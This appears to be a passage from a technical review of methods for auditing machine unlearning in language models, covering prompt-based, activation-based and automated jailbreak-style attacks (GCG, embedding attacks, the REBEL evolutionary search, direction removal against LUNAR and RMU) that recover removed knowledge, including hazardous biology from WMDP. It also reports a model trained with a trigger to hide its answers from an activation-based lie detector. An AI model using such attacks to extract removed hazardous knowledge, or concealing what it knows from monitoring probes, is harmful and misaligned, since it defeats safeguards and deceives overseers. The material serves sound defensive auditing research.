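For each test that puts examples in the prompt, an auditor should record how many were used and where they came from. At least one source should be unrelated to the forget set, and one should be close to it. The number of examples that recovers the most knowledge varies, so testing only one number can understate how much can be recovered.

The auditor should also check each example for overlap with the question that follows. Two WMDP questions may concern the same organism or even the same study, in which case the first can reveal the answer to the second. Diamant and colleagues dropped one automated jailbreak because its prompts repeatedly included such clues.

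Evaluators should also record the format of the solved answers, including whether they are letters or words and which letters appear. In Doshi and Stickland's sample prompt, three of the five solved answers are A, which could push a weakened model towards A on the next question.

Finally, the base model has to answer the same questions with the same examples. Unless its score collapses, which would mean the prompt is faulty, that score is the right ceiling for measuring recovery. With general biology examples, Zephyr's base model scored 63.6% instead of 65.9%. Using the lower score as the ceiling, the examples recovered 79% of what ELM had removed, compared with 74% using the higher one. The unlearned model should also answer safe questions with the same examples. If its score on those falls to chance, its score on the forget set can't count as a pass.

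## Reading and altering the model's activations

A prompt can fail to elicit knowledge because the model no longer answers properly. An auditor with access to the activations can look for the answer there before the model writes anything.

Reading a model's activations shows what information is present at one point in the computation, without changing the model's answer. Altering them partway through changes the input to later layers and may change the answer, so it tests whether the rest of the model can still use the information it has. The two methods can give very different results, as they did when Łucki and colleagues tried both on the unlearning method RMU.

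### The logit lens

A model normally turns its last layer's output into logits by multiplying it by a fixed matrix E, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer. The auditor runs a question through the model, copies the list of numbers h that the residual stream holds after layer ℓ, and computes

D = softmax(E h),

where softmax is the usual conversion of logits into probabilities. Repeating this at every layer gives a series of provisional answers. It works because each layer adds to the same running total, so a likely answer often becomes visible well before the last layer.

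The lens isn't trained, so it can't learn the answers from the auditor. But a middle layer may hold information in a form that E doesn't translate. A variant called the tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings.

### Recovering deleted facts from the middle layers

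In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used the logit lens to look for facts they had deleted from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They deleted each fact by model editing, which changes a few weight matrices to alter a single fact. In their example, the deleted answer, "Spain", appears among the likely tokens in the middle layers but is gone by the final layer.

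An attack can be counted as successful if the answer is anywhere in a list of B candidates. Someone stealing an account may get several attempts at the password, and someone harassing a person can write to every email address on the list. A person who asked for their work address to be deleted may also object if an attack reliably puts it on a short list.

One attack lists the most probable tokens in several middle layers. Another lists the tokens whose probability changes most between one layer and the next, since the probability of a suppressed answer has to rise before the model can lower it. A third samples answers to paraphrases of the question and needs only text access.

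The main test used 587 facts from the CounterFact dataset that GPT-J answered correctly, each with a one-token answer. The table shows how often the answer was among 20 candidates after deletion with ROME, an editing method that changes a single layer. The last column shows the accuracy lost on similar facts that the model should have kept.

| What the edit trained the model to do | Likely tokens in middle layers | Tokens that rise or fall | Paraphrases | Accuracy lost nearby (points) |
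|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a meaningless reply | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% | 3.8 |
| Make the answer less probable | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% | 8.7 |
| Give a false answer | 99.2% | 99.8% | 20.1% | 9.6 |
| Keep the answer out of the top tokens in middle layers | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% | 6.4 |
| Spread the probability evenly in middle layers | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% | 6.3 |
| Make the answer less probable for paraphrases too | 56.4% | 60.7% | 29.3% | 6.2 |

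Even with a single guess, the best attack succeeded 18% of the time against the edit that makes the model give a meaningless reply. Attacks on this kind of edit succeeded most often, 89% of the time, on a second dataset with MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers.

One failed experiment gives a useful ceiling. An attempted edit left GPT-J unchanged, and the three attacks then found 99%, 97% and 76% of the answers. So on CounterFact, training the model to give a false answer left the true one as readable as if nobody had edited the model. (On the second dataset, the first attack found only 21% after the same kind of edit.)

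The study has no equivalent baseline. If a question asks for a country and the answer is Spain, a model that never knew the answer might still include Spain among 20 candidates. A control model never trained on the facts would show how much of the 38% comes from lucky guesses.

The defences mostly stopped the attacks they were designed for. Keeping the answer out of the top tokens worked against the first attack but much less well against the second. Spreading the probability evenly worked against both but did nothing against paraphrases. The defence trained on paraphrases worked only when the attacker used those exact paraphrases. Patil and colleagues could make paraphrasing less successful with more aggressive edits, but these lowered accuracy on similar facts by 27.8 points. An auditor who used only the logit lens would have approved the fifth edit in the table, even though simple rewording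 still recovered more than a quarter of the facts.

### Linear probes and what they learn

A linear probe is a small classifier that looks for information in whatever form the model stores it. To test for knowledge of Harry Potter, an auditor could write true and false statements about the books, run each one through the model and copy the activations h at the last token. The probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

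where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. The auditor then tries the probe on statements left out of the training. Accuracy above chance means that true and false statements produce systematically different activations.

Training a supervised probe requires right answers, and the probe may learn the task from them. Suppose the true statements in an audit tend to be longer, or "Gryffindor" is usually correct. The activations encode the length and the words of any text, so a probe could do well on a model that had never been trained on the books. When Lynch and colleagues probed WHP and the original Llama-2 model, the supervised probes were more accurate than both models' own answers, which may partly reflect what the probes learned in training.

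Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorize labels. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same probes to predict those labels. Nothing in ELMo could correspond to the random labels, so a probe could get them right only by memorizing them.

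A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A more complex probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe did very slightly better on the real labels, but it can memorize almost any labels, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores selectivity.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this one because it gives a word the same label every time. In the real task, a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the control may be a poor match.

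The first safeguard in an audit of unlearning is to split the data by fact. If one wording of a fact is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe can learn the answer from the training data. When answers recur in both sets, training a probe on random labels is a useful control because it shows how accurate a probe can be just by recognizing familiar words. When no answers recur, the control isn't useful because its accuracy will be at chance automatically.

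Neither safeguard removes clues in the wording of the statements. To account for those clues, the auditor needs to train and test the same kind of probe on a never-trained control. If accuracy is 70% on the control and 72% on the unlearned model, the probe provides almost no evidence that the unlearned model retains the knowledge.

### A recognition test for unlearned models

Police examiners sometimes show a suspect a true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) applies the same idea to multiple-choice questions and tests it on unlearned models.

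The method copies the activations at the last token of each option. It takes questions the model is known to answer correctly, subtracts the average for the wrong options from the activations for the right one, and averages these differences to get a single direction. For a new question, it picks the option whose activations point furthest along that direction. The test questions exclude those used to find the direction.

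When prompts told eight models to hide what they knew, the method still found the right answer 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models didn't know, it scored 28% to 40%. That range is the right baseline, because the wording of the options can push the score above the 25% expected from guessing. After unlearning, the scores fell sharply.

| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
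|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, RMU | 85% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RMU | 85% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NPO | 85% | 38% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 91% | 46% |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 91% | 51% |

The baseline was 35% for both Gemma and Qwen. Dingeto takes a fall to this level as evidence that the knowledge is gone rather than held back, although he accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of it. He defines erasure as the case where no prompt recovers the knowledge, and he classes RMU and NPO as erasure on that basis.

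That classification is wrong for at least one of these combinations. Łucki and colleagues found a prefix that restored most of the biology accuracy Zephyr had lost to RMU. RMU scrambles activations on hazardous text, so a method that reads activations on hazardous questions without the prefix will probably find little, however much knowledge remains in the weights. The test does distinguish a model whose activations represent the correct answer but whose output withholds it from a model whose activations don't represent it during that run.

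### Traces in the weights

An auditor can also examine the weights directly, without asking any questions. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked at the part of each layer called the MLP, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

o = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … .

The vectors v are part of the weights, and the coefficients m depend on the text. Multiplying a vector by the matrix E, as in the logit lens, shows which tokens the vector promotes. One vector in Llama-2's chat model promotes "Harry", "Hog", "Ministry", "Herm" and "wand".

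Each of the two models the researchers studied has about 352,000 such vectors. GPT-4 scored the token lists for how clearly they expressed a concept, and the researchers checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. They then added random noise to each chosen vector and kept it only if the model's answers about that concept changed while its answers about other concepts stayed much the same. This left 285 vectors, for concepts such as Netflix and the Olympic Games.

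Gradient ascent, NPO and similar methods substantially changed what Llama-2 wrote about a concept but barely changed the concept's vector. The overlap between the vector's top 200 tokens before and after unlearning, measured as the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either, was at least 0.98. It was between 0.73 and 0.81 with MEMIT, and 0.02 with Needle, which damages the vector directly.

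An intact vector is a reason to suspect that the knowledge remains, but it does not prove that anyone can retrieve it, since earlier layers might stop activating the vector. Hong and colleagues therefore measured the vectors' activation coefficients while asking the model questions about ten concepts. The average coefficient was 2.50 in the original model and 1.42 after unlearning with DPO. A jailbreak prompt raised the unlearned model's average to 2.16, which they interpret as the jailbreak bypassing the unlearning. But the same prompt raised the original model's average from 2.50 to 3.58, so it increases the activation of these vectors with or without unlearning.

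Attacking the model after removing the vector gives better evidence. When the unlearning methods were set to largely preserve Llama-2's answers about other concepts, jailbreaks recovered almost nothing after Needle, which scrambles the vector, but considerably more after the fine-tuning methods. The vectors must therefore matter for these concepts. But Hong and colleagues chose concepts that are concentrated in a single vector, and much of what a model knows may be spread over many. They also searched only the MLPs, so scrambling a vector wouldn't show that the concept was gone from the rest of the model.

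A change in the weights may also be too broad. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) checks for this by comparing how much unlearning changes the model around the forgotten concept and around closely related concepts that the model should keep.

### Removing a direction

The most common way to alter activations is to remove a single direction. The attacker averages the activations over two sets of runs that differ in one respect, such as prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, which the attacker scales to length 1 and calls r. During later runs, each list of activations h becomes

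h − (h·r) r.

The product h·r measures how far h points along r, so the formula removes the part of h along r and leaves the rest unchanged. If unlearning works by shifting activations in one direction, removing the part along that direction cancels the shift.

If altering activations along a single direction recovers the knowledge, that is strong evidence that the model already had it, because one direction can't contain hundreds of separate answers. The direction may still favour one answer letter, so an auditor should also try random directions, which ought to have no effect.

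How much knowledge is recovered by removing a direction from a model's activations depends heavily on the direction. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* covers six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one, treated with a variant of RMU, removing the direction behind refusals cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to zero but recovered no biology knowledge. Removing a different direction, the average difference between the base and unlearned models on forget-set text, recovered 61% of the lost accuracy in the same model. Removing this kind of direction recovered only 19% in a model trained to say "I don't know". It recovered 64% in the NPO model, but that model wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so the higher score is weak evidence of recovered knowledge. Removing random directions had no significant effect on any of the models.

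### How red-teaming undid LUNAR

*LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic for unlearning. The method averages a model's activations on questions the model can't or won't answer, such as questions about imaginary countries, and subtracts the average of its activations on the forget set. It then retrains one matrix in one MLP so that activations on forget-set questions shift by this difference and activations on other questions stay the same. The model then responds to a forgotten question as it would to an unanswerable one. For example, when asked for the date of a contract between two invented companies, it responds that it cannot determine it.

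Shen and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knew the exact shift could undo it by subtraction. On Llama-2-7B, the answers after subtraction had no words in common with the correct ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that refusal covers a broad region of activations while a fact needs a precise position, so reversing the shift doesn't return the activations to where they started.

Red-teaming of LUNAR in 2026 reached a very different result on the same model, using invented contracts from the same benchmark. The unlearned model initially gave the right answer about 5% of the time. The first attack used both the original and the unlearned weights. Subtracting one matrix from the other gives the edit, ΔW, which turned out to be almost rank-one, meaning that it is nearly the product of two vectors:

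ΔW ≈ s u vᵀ.

For any input x, the edit adds s(v·x)u to the layer's output. The amount varies with x, but the direction is always u. Removing that direction from the output raised accuracy on the forget set to 100%.

This attack needs the original weights, so it matters mainly as evidence about removal. It shows that the unlearned model still contained everything needed to answer.

The second attack is the more realistic threat because it used only the unlearned model's weights. At each layer, the attacker compared the model's average activations on forget-set questions it refused with those on other questions it answered. The difference was by far the largest at the layer LUNAR had edited, so the attacker needed to know which questions to ask but not where the edit was. The direction of this difference was nearly the same as the direction from the first attack, with a cosine similarity of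 0.988, where 1 means identical. Shifting the activations back along it raised accuracy to 45%.

Too small a shift gave plausible but wrong answers, and too large a shift gave garbage. This may explain why the earlier reversal failed, since it subtracted the full intended shift, and garbage would also share no words with the right answers. The red-teaming also covered only the single-layer version of LUNAR, whereas Shen and colleagues attacked a stronger version with edits in several layers, so that version might still resist the red-teaming attack.

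A third attack retrained the model, rewarding it for answers that overlapped with the true ones, and raised accuracy from 5% to 60%. Most of the changes were in layers before the edited one, which suggests that the model learned to bypass the edit. The accuracy gain is weaker evidence of stored knowledge, because the rewards also gave the model information about the true answers.

### What the results justify

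If making the same change to the activations for every question restores the answers, and random changes don't, the knowledge was still in the weights and the claim of removal is false. A user might still be unable to retrieve it through a chat product. If the change restores nothing, the auditor has shown only that this direction, at this strength, doesn't recover the knowledge.

When a reading succeeds on held-out facts and a control model scores clearly lower, this shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but not that the model uses it. To test for use separately, Dingeto added the recognition direction to the activations of a wrong option. Gemma then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

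Failing to find knowledge in a model's activations justifies the weakest conclusions. In Gemma, the recognition signal was at the baseline in the early layers, reached 85% in the middle and fell back towards the baseline near the end, so an auditor who read only one layer could easily have missed it. Later layers may also compute an answer that isn't yet detectable in the layer the auditor reads.

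Dingeto also trained a model to defeat his test. The model answered 71% of questions correctly when given a trigger and concealed its answers otherwise. Without the trigger, the test's reading fell to 34%, against a baseline of 31%, and more powerful probes also found nothing. But the model's answers were right only 11% of the time, far enough below chance to show that it was still computing the right answer somewhere.

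## Automated search for prompts that recover knowledge

Researchers wrote most of the prompts described so far before seeing how the unlearned model would respond. A fixed list tends to underestimate leakage because each prompt is a guess about where the unlearning is weak, and a failed guess does nothing to improve the next one. Developers can also train a model to withstand a list they know about, as Patil and colleagues did with paraphrases, without protecting it against other wordings. An automated search tries a prompt, measures how close the model came to the hidden answer, and uses the result to choose the next prompt.

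### What a search tries to achieve

Gradient-guided search looks for a string of tokens to add to a question. If x is the question, q is the added string and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of a response the attacker wants, the search tries to minimize

−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, q, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

which is small when the model is likely to write that response. Nobody can change a token by a small amount, so the search uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would help most, then tests those candidates and keeps the best. The standard algorithm, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), usually produces gibberish, and it failed on RMU until Łucki and colleagues modified it.

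In an embedding-space attack, the attacker inserts embeddings (the lists of numbers that enter a model's first layer) that match no token and adjusts them gradually to minimize the same quantity. This is much faster than searching over tokens, but the attacker needs the model's weights both to find the embeddings and to use them.

Evolutionary search can find prompts that recover knowledge without using gradients. A second language model rewrites the question in many ways, a judge scores the answers for leakage, and the second model then rewrites the highest-scoring prompts. For open questions, the attacker needs only text access because the search maximizes the judge's score.

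If a gradient attack aims for a response that contains the hidden answer, the search may supply that answer itself instead of recovering it from the model. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, aimed embedding attacks at the true TOFU answers and needed about three inserted embeddings on average, whether the model had unlearned the TOFU data or had never seen it. A single embedding could make a model output 150 random characters. A safer target is an opening phrase in which the model agrees to answer, leaving it to supply the fact.

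### Inputs that correspond to no words

*Soft Prompt Threats* used safer targets of this kind on WHP, with 55 trivia questions about the books. The researchers tuned either a separate set of embeddings for each question or one set shared by all, and checked the model's answer after each of 100 tuning steps. In some runs, they also decoded answers from the middle layers, as the logit lens does. A question counted as recovered if any of the answers contained the right keyword. The table gives results for attacks with a single inserted embedding.

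| Model and attack | Answers checked per question | Questions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2, plain questions | 1 | 34.5% |
| WHP, plain questions | 1 | 3.6% |
| WHP, repeated sampling | 100 | 27.8% |
| WHP, separate embedding for each question | 100 | 20.0% |
| WHP, one shared embedding | 100 | 25.5% |
| WHP, one shared embedding, middle layers included | 100 per layer | 30.9% |

Combining embedding attacks with repeated sampling recovered 38.2%, more than the original model scored. But the original model had only one try at each question and would surely have scored higher with a hundred.

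Repeated sampling did about as well as the embedding attacks, though its individual answers were right less often (3.6%, compared with 9.7% for attacks that triggered the intended opening). More powerful attacks did worse. A shared embedding beat separate ones, and inserting 20 embeddings recovered less than inserting one, probably because the search overfitted to the intended opening.

The best evidence that WHP retained the knowledge is that an embedding tuned on a quarter of the questions recovered the answers to 28.6% of the others, about 12 of 42. The embedding can't have contained those answers, because the tuning didn't use those questions.

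On TOFU, the attack raised the word overlap between the model's answers and the true answers from below 0.3 to around 0.5 for two unlearning methods. This is weaker evidence, because a wrong answer can share many words with the true one, and the experiment had no control model that was never trained on the true answers.

### Suffixes that work on other questions and models

Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, studied how well prompt suffixes found by gradient-guided search transfer. They used NPO to make each of ten copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget a different famous person, then tuned each suffix on several questions at once so that it would work on others.

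In the easiest setting, the attacker had the test questions. In a harder one, the attacker knew only which person the model had been trained to forget, and practised on questions that GPT-4 wrote about that person. In the hardest, the attacker practised on questions about five other people, using models trained to forget them. Yuan and colleagues also compared suffixes tuned on the unlearned model with suffixes tuned on the base model.

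Suffixes worked best when the attacker had the test questions, raising the score by up to 15.25 points. The gains were smaller in the harder settings but still exceeded those from fixed attack questions written by GPT-4. Suffixes tuned on the base model did almost as well as those tuned on the unlearned model, and better when the attacker knew only the person's name. An attacker with the base model has no need to attack the unlearned one, so this transfer is mainly useful to auditors, who could run one search on the base model and try the suffix on several unlearned versions.

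The paper's main claim is that suffixes recovered the knowledge in 54% of questions (55.2% in the abstract) without access to the unlearned model. This figure seems to be an average overlap rather than a share of questions, because the paper plots the average share of the reference answer's words that appear, in order, in the model's answer. Models treated with NPO scored about 40% on this measure without any attack, so the suffixes seem to account for only about 15 points of the figure.

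The suffixes were also tuned to produce responses containing the hidden answers, so those tuned on the test questions might have contained hints. Suffixes tuned on questions about other people are very unlikely to have contained such hints, which makes the smaller gains in the hardest setting more convincing.

A search may fail because its algorithm is weak. *POPS* (2026) attacked models that read images as well as text. In its tests, GCG recovered 48% of the unlearned knowledge and a newer method recovered 82%. The newer method also perturbs the model's weights, so better prompts may not explain the whole difference.

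### REBEL: evolving prompts with an attacker and a judge

REBEL, the evolutionary search by Rybak and colleagues, targets the unlearned model and uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as both attacker and judge.

The search first tries each TOFU question as written and stops if the answer leaks. Otherwise, the attacker writes 1,500 variants, the target answers each one, and the judge compares the responses with the hidden answer. If none leaks it, the attacker rewrites each of the 20 highest-scoring prompts 80 times. Three smaller rounds of 600, 320 and 200 prompts follow, for a maximum of 4,220 variants. The attacker is instructed to abandon prompts that scored badly, develop those with middling scores and polish those that nearly worked.

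The attacker also has access to the hidden answer. Its instructions forbid putting the answer in the prompt, but for a question about where an invented author grew up, one successful prompt mentions Karachi. The next section discusses how much of REBEL's success reflects knowledge the models retained.

On WMDP's multiple-choice questions, the search succeeds when the model assigns the highest probability to the correct letter. The attacker sees the probabilities of all the options, so this version needs more than text access.

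The table compares REBEL with asking once and with sampling up to 1,000 answers to an unchanged prompt. The TOFU results use 400 questions about 20 authors and a target model with about 1 billion parameters. The WMDP results use 100 biology questions and a target model with 8 billion parameters. IDKNLL trains a model directly on "I don't know" answers, while IDKDPO trains it to prefer those answers to the true ones. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own predictions after lowering the scores of unwanted tokens.

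| Method | TOFU, asked once | TOFU, 1,000 samples | TOFU, REBEL | WMDP, asked once | WMDP, 1,000 samples | WMDP, REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDKNLL | 0.5% | 3.25% | 22% | 32% | 66% | 93% |
| IDKDPO | 0% | 4.75% | 22% | 28% | 58% | 69% |
| SimNPO | 2% | 45.25% | 60% | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% | 25% | 44% | 60% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 1.75% | 8.25% | 21% | 24% | 31% |
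| AltPO | 1.5% | 13.25% | 30% | – | – | – |
| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.5% | – | – | – |
| UNDIAL | – | – | – | 26% | 51% | 85% |

REBEL beat repeated sampling in every case, but it could make up to 4,220 attempts, compared with 1,000 for repeated sampling. For SimNPO on TOFU, going from 500 samples to 1,000 added four points. If every further doubling added as much, 4,220 samples would reach about 54%, so most of REBEL's rise from 2% to 60% probably comes from asking many times. For IDKDPO, the same doubling added only a quarter of a point, and more sampling would be unlikely to come close to REBEL's 22%, so changing the prompt clearly mattered there.

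It is less clear that evolving the prompts helped, because Rybak and colleagues did not compare REBEL with 4,220 rewordings written without feedback. In preliminary tests on SimNPO with 200 questions, a search with many variants and few rounds recovered 47.5%, while one with fewer variants and many rounds recovered 51%. Most of the successful prompts appeared in the early rounds, so much of the benefit may come from the variety of wordings.

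In the WMDP column, SimNPO's 33% may reflect a fixed preference for one letter rather than strong resistance. In two published examples on unrelated questions, the SimNPO model initially assigned probabilities of 85% and 82% to B, and nearly all of the rest to D. Diamant and colleagues' results suggested the same fault in this method. IDKNLL's 93% doesn't mean that it knew 93% of the answers, because a model with no knowledge and only weak preferences between letters could easily choose the correct one at some point during thousands of rewordings.

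Ordinary tests did not predict these results. Models treated with NPO and SimNPO had similar accuracy on plain WMDP questions and relearned the material at similar speeds, yet REBEL succeeded almost twice as often against NPO. On TOFU, SimNPO was weaker than NPO.

The judge also made both false-negative and false-positive errors. The target named Karachi in reply to the plain question, but the judge scored that answer at only 0.20, so the search continued for two rounds and recorded a recovery that had needed no search. In another case, the hidden answer was that no public information exists about an author's next book, and the judge scored an invented title as a leak. An auditor should remove questions like this before starting.

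Gupta and colleagues, who used a version of REBEL, reported 84.3% for RMU on TOFU, compared with 16.5% here. Their looser scoring rule may partly explain the difference, although their model and forget set were also different. Their judge's scores had a correlation of 0.924 with simple word overlap, which suggests that the judge often gave high scores to similar wording, whether or not the fact was right.

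### Choosing a budget

The search budget should match the attacks the model is supposed to withstand. For a chat product, this is the number of queries an attacker could plausibly make before running out of money or getting blocked. Someone who has downloaded the weights faces no such limit, so the budget is better measured in computation.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between improving a prompt and sampling answers to it. They tested jailbreaks for harmful requests, but the same choice arises in an unlearning audit. GCG normally uses less than 0.01% of its computation to generate the single answer by which its success is judged. Sampling more answers raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation, and it could change which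 model looked safest.

Beyer and colleagues count about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token a model processes, plus four more when the attack computes gradients. By this measure, an attempt by REBEL takes more computation than sampling an answer. On TOFU, the attacker and judge have about 7 billion parameters each and the target has 1 billion. If all the texts are similar in length, writing, answering and judging a new prompt takes nearly twice as much computation as answering and judging an old one.

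If the threat has no obvious limit that could set the search budget, the auditor can first run the search on a model trained only to refuse, and set the budget at the point where success levels off. The auditor should fix the budget before testing the unlearned model, then use the same budget for the base model and the never-trained control.

### Reporting success against queries

A single success rate doesn't show how much effort the search took. For each question, the auditor should record how many queries it took to get the first leak, then plot the share of questions recovered within 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 queries, up to the full budget. If the curve is still rising at the end, a larger budget would probably have recovered more.

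Reisizadeh and colleagues summarize the curve for repeated sampling as

L_k = 1 − (1 − L₁)k^(−γ),

where L_k is the leakage after k answers and a larger γ means that leakage grows faster. On TOFU, γ was 0.359 before unlearning, 0.223 after NPO and 0.155 for the never-trained control, so the auditor should plot the control's curve alongside the unlearned model's.

The formula was designed for independent answers to one prompt. In an evolutionary search, each prompt depends on earlier results, and one good early variant can affect every later prompt, so the auditor should run the whole search several times and report the range of results. REBEL stops at the first leak, which may be a lucky sample, so each successful prompt is worth rerunning to see how often it works.

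### Keeping search and scoring apart

A search can overfit its training questions, so its success on them may overstate how well it works on other questions. Choosing settings on the same questions used for scoring causes a milder form of this problem. *Soft Prompt Threats* reported 27.8% for repeated sampling after trying five temperatures on the 55 questions it used for scoring, compared with 23.6% at the standard temperature of 1.

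*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, divides its harmful requests into training, development and test sets. An audit can likewise use one set of questions for the search, another for choosing settings and the best prompt, and a third for the final score. TOFU questions should be divided by author, because questions about the same author share facts. The jailbreak study also found that rewarding an attacker model only for success could narrow the range of attacks it wrote, which is another reason to run several separate searches.

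REBEL has no such division, since it runs a new search for every question it scores. This is a reasonable way to find out whether any prompt works, but a real attacker usually doesn't have the answer to guide the search. To estimate what that attacker could do, an auditor could develop general prompt patterns on some authors and then apply them unchanged to authors the attacker model has never seen, so that any answers recovered can't have come from the patterns.

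## Telling recall from re-teaching

A correct answer from an unlearned model may come from its weights or from the attack. A prompt can state the answer, hint at it, or explain enough of the subject for the model to work it out. A model that has lost the knowledge will then appear to have kept it.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) use the title of their paper, *UnUnlearning*, to mean putting removed knowledge back into a model through its prompt. In their example, a model defines a cat as anything with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. A developer then removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and then ask about tigers. Removing those features too would damage what the model knows about zebras. In a more serious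 example, a model knows plenty of chemistry but has lost the meaning of the word "bomb", and a user describes a substance with the right properties.

Even retraining from scratch would not prevent this, because a model that never saw the word can still pick it up from the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to stop harmful uses also need to filter prompts and responses. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiments to show how often a real model could rebuild expert knowledge from a description. The danger is greatest when a short description has consequences the user couldn't work out alone, since a user who has to supply most of the answer gains little from the model.

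In an audit, a successful prompt of this kind refutes a company's claim that its product can't help anyone build a weapon. If the company claims only that the developer removed the knowledge, the same prompt produces a false positive.

A clue re-teaches the target knowledge if a model without that knowledge could use the prompt to work out the answer. A description of Einstein that omits his name doesn't do this, because a model that was never trained on text about him couldn't name him from the description.

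### How much a prompt can carry

Strings found by automated search are usually gibberish, so reading them doesn't reveal whether they contain clues. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* estimates how much information they could hold. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits, so a 100-token prefix can hold about 1,500 bits. The answer to a four-option question takes 2 bits. The prefix that Łucki and colleagues used against RMU gave nearly 55% accuracy on about 1,300 biology questions. Those correct answers amount to 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits, so the prefix could have held all of them.

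The requirement is lower still, because guessing alone gives a score of 25%. A 1,040-bit message with the answers to 40% of the questions would raise a guesser's score to 55%.

But capacity is only an upper limit on the information a text conveys. A hundred tokens of Hindi filler have the same capacity but don't contain the answers to a biology exam. For a string to supply those answers, someone would have to encode them in it, and the model would have to decode them and match each one to its question, which nobody trained Zephyr to do.

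A stronger objection to the re-teaching explanation is that the search had little information about the answers. Łucki and colleagues tuned their prefix on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. The search never used the other answers, so it could not have written them into the prefix directly. It could have added some of that information indirectly, because it also favoured prefixes that brought the unlearned model's activations closer to those of the base model, which still has the biology knowledge. But this information would have come from the base model's activations on a handful of texts, an unlikely source for hundreds of answers. A cautious auditor can repeat the search without the activation-matching part of the objective.

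A string's capacity to carry the answer matters much more when the attacker tunes a new string for every question. The same paper does this to measure the adversarial compression ratio, which is the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. In the multiple-choice version, the search could use five tokens per question, which can carry about 75 bits. The answer is only 2 bits, so a successful search is very weak evidence that the model knew it.

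The ratio is more informative for written answers, where a value above 1 means that the prompt was shorter than the answer. On WMDP biology, the median was 2.50 for the base Zephyr model, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. On chemistry, which neither method had targeted, the medians were between 1.57 and 1.67 for all three. The researchers treat memorization in this sense as strong evidence that unlearning failed. However, any language model can complete a predictable phrase from a short prompt, so a ratio of 1.25 means little without the ratio for a never-trained control. Success rates on this task also call for caution, because the NPO model's was higher than the base model's, and unlearning is very unlikely to have taught it biology.

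### A prefix that helped an ordinary model

The researchers also tried to show re-teaching directly. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, on the WMDP biology test until it had memorized the answers. They then tuned a prefix on this copy using seven of the questions, and put it before every question they asked the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, about 177 more right answers. They take this as evidence that an optimized prefix can inject knowledge of the forget set.

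A simpler explanation is that the prefix may have helped the original model handle multiple-choice questions. That model already scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, so it knew some biology. The search judged prefixes only by the seven questions, whose answers amount to 14 bits, so nothing rewarded it for adding hints about the other 1,266. Some leakage is conceivable, because the copy contained all the answers and the tuning ran through its weights, but the experiment can't distinguish leakage from better test-taking.

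Two further runs could distinguish recall from re-teaching. In one, the researchers would tune a prefix on the original model, without the memorizing copy. If that prefix helped as much as the one tuned on the copy, the memorized answers would not be the cause of the improvement. In the other, they would make the copy memorize randomly shuffled answers. If the resulting prefix moved the original model towards those false answers, it would be carrying information about the answers the copy had memorized.

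Even without these runs, the result matters for audits. A prefix can add 14 points to the score of a model that has not been unlearned, so some of the rise after unlearning may be the same effect. As with solved examples, the right ceiling is the base model's score with the same prefix.

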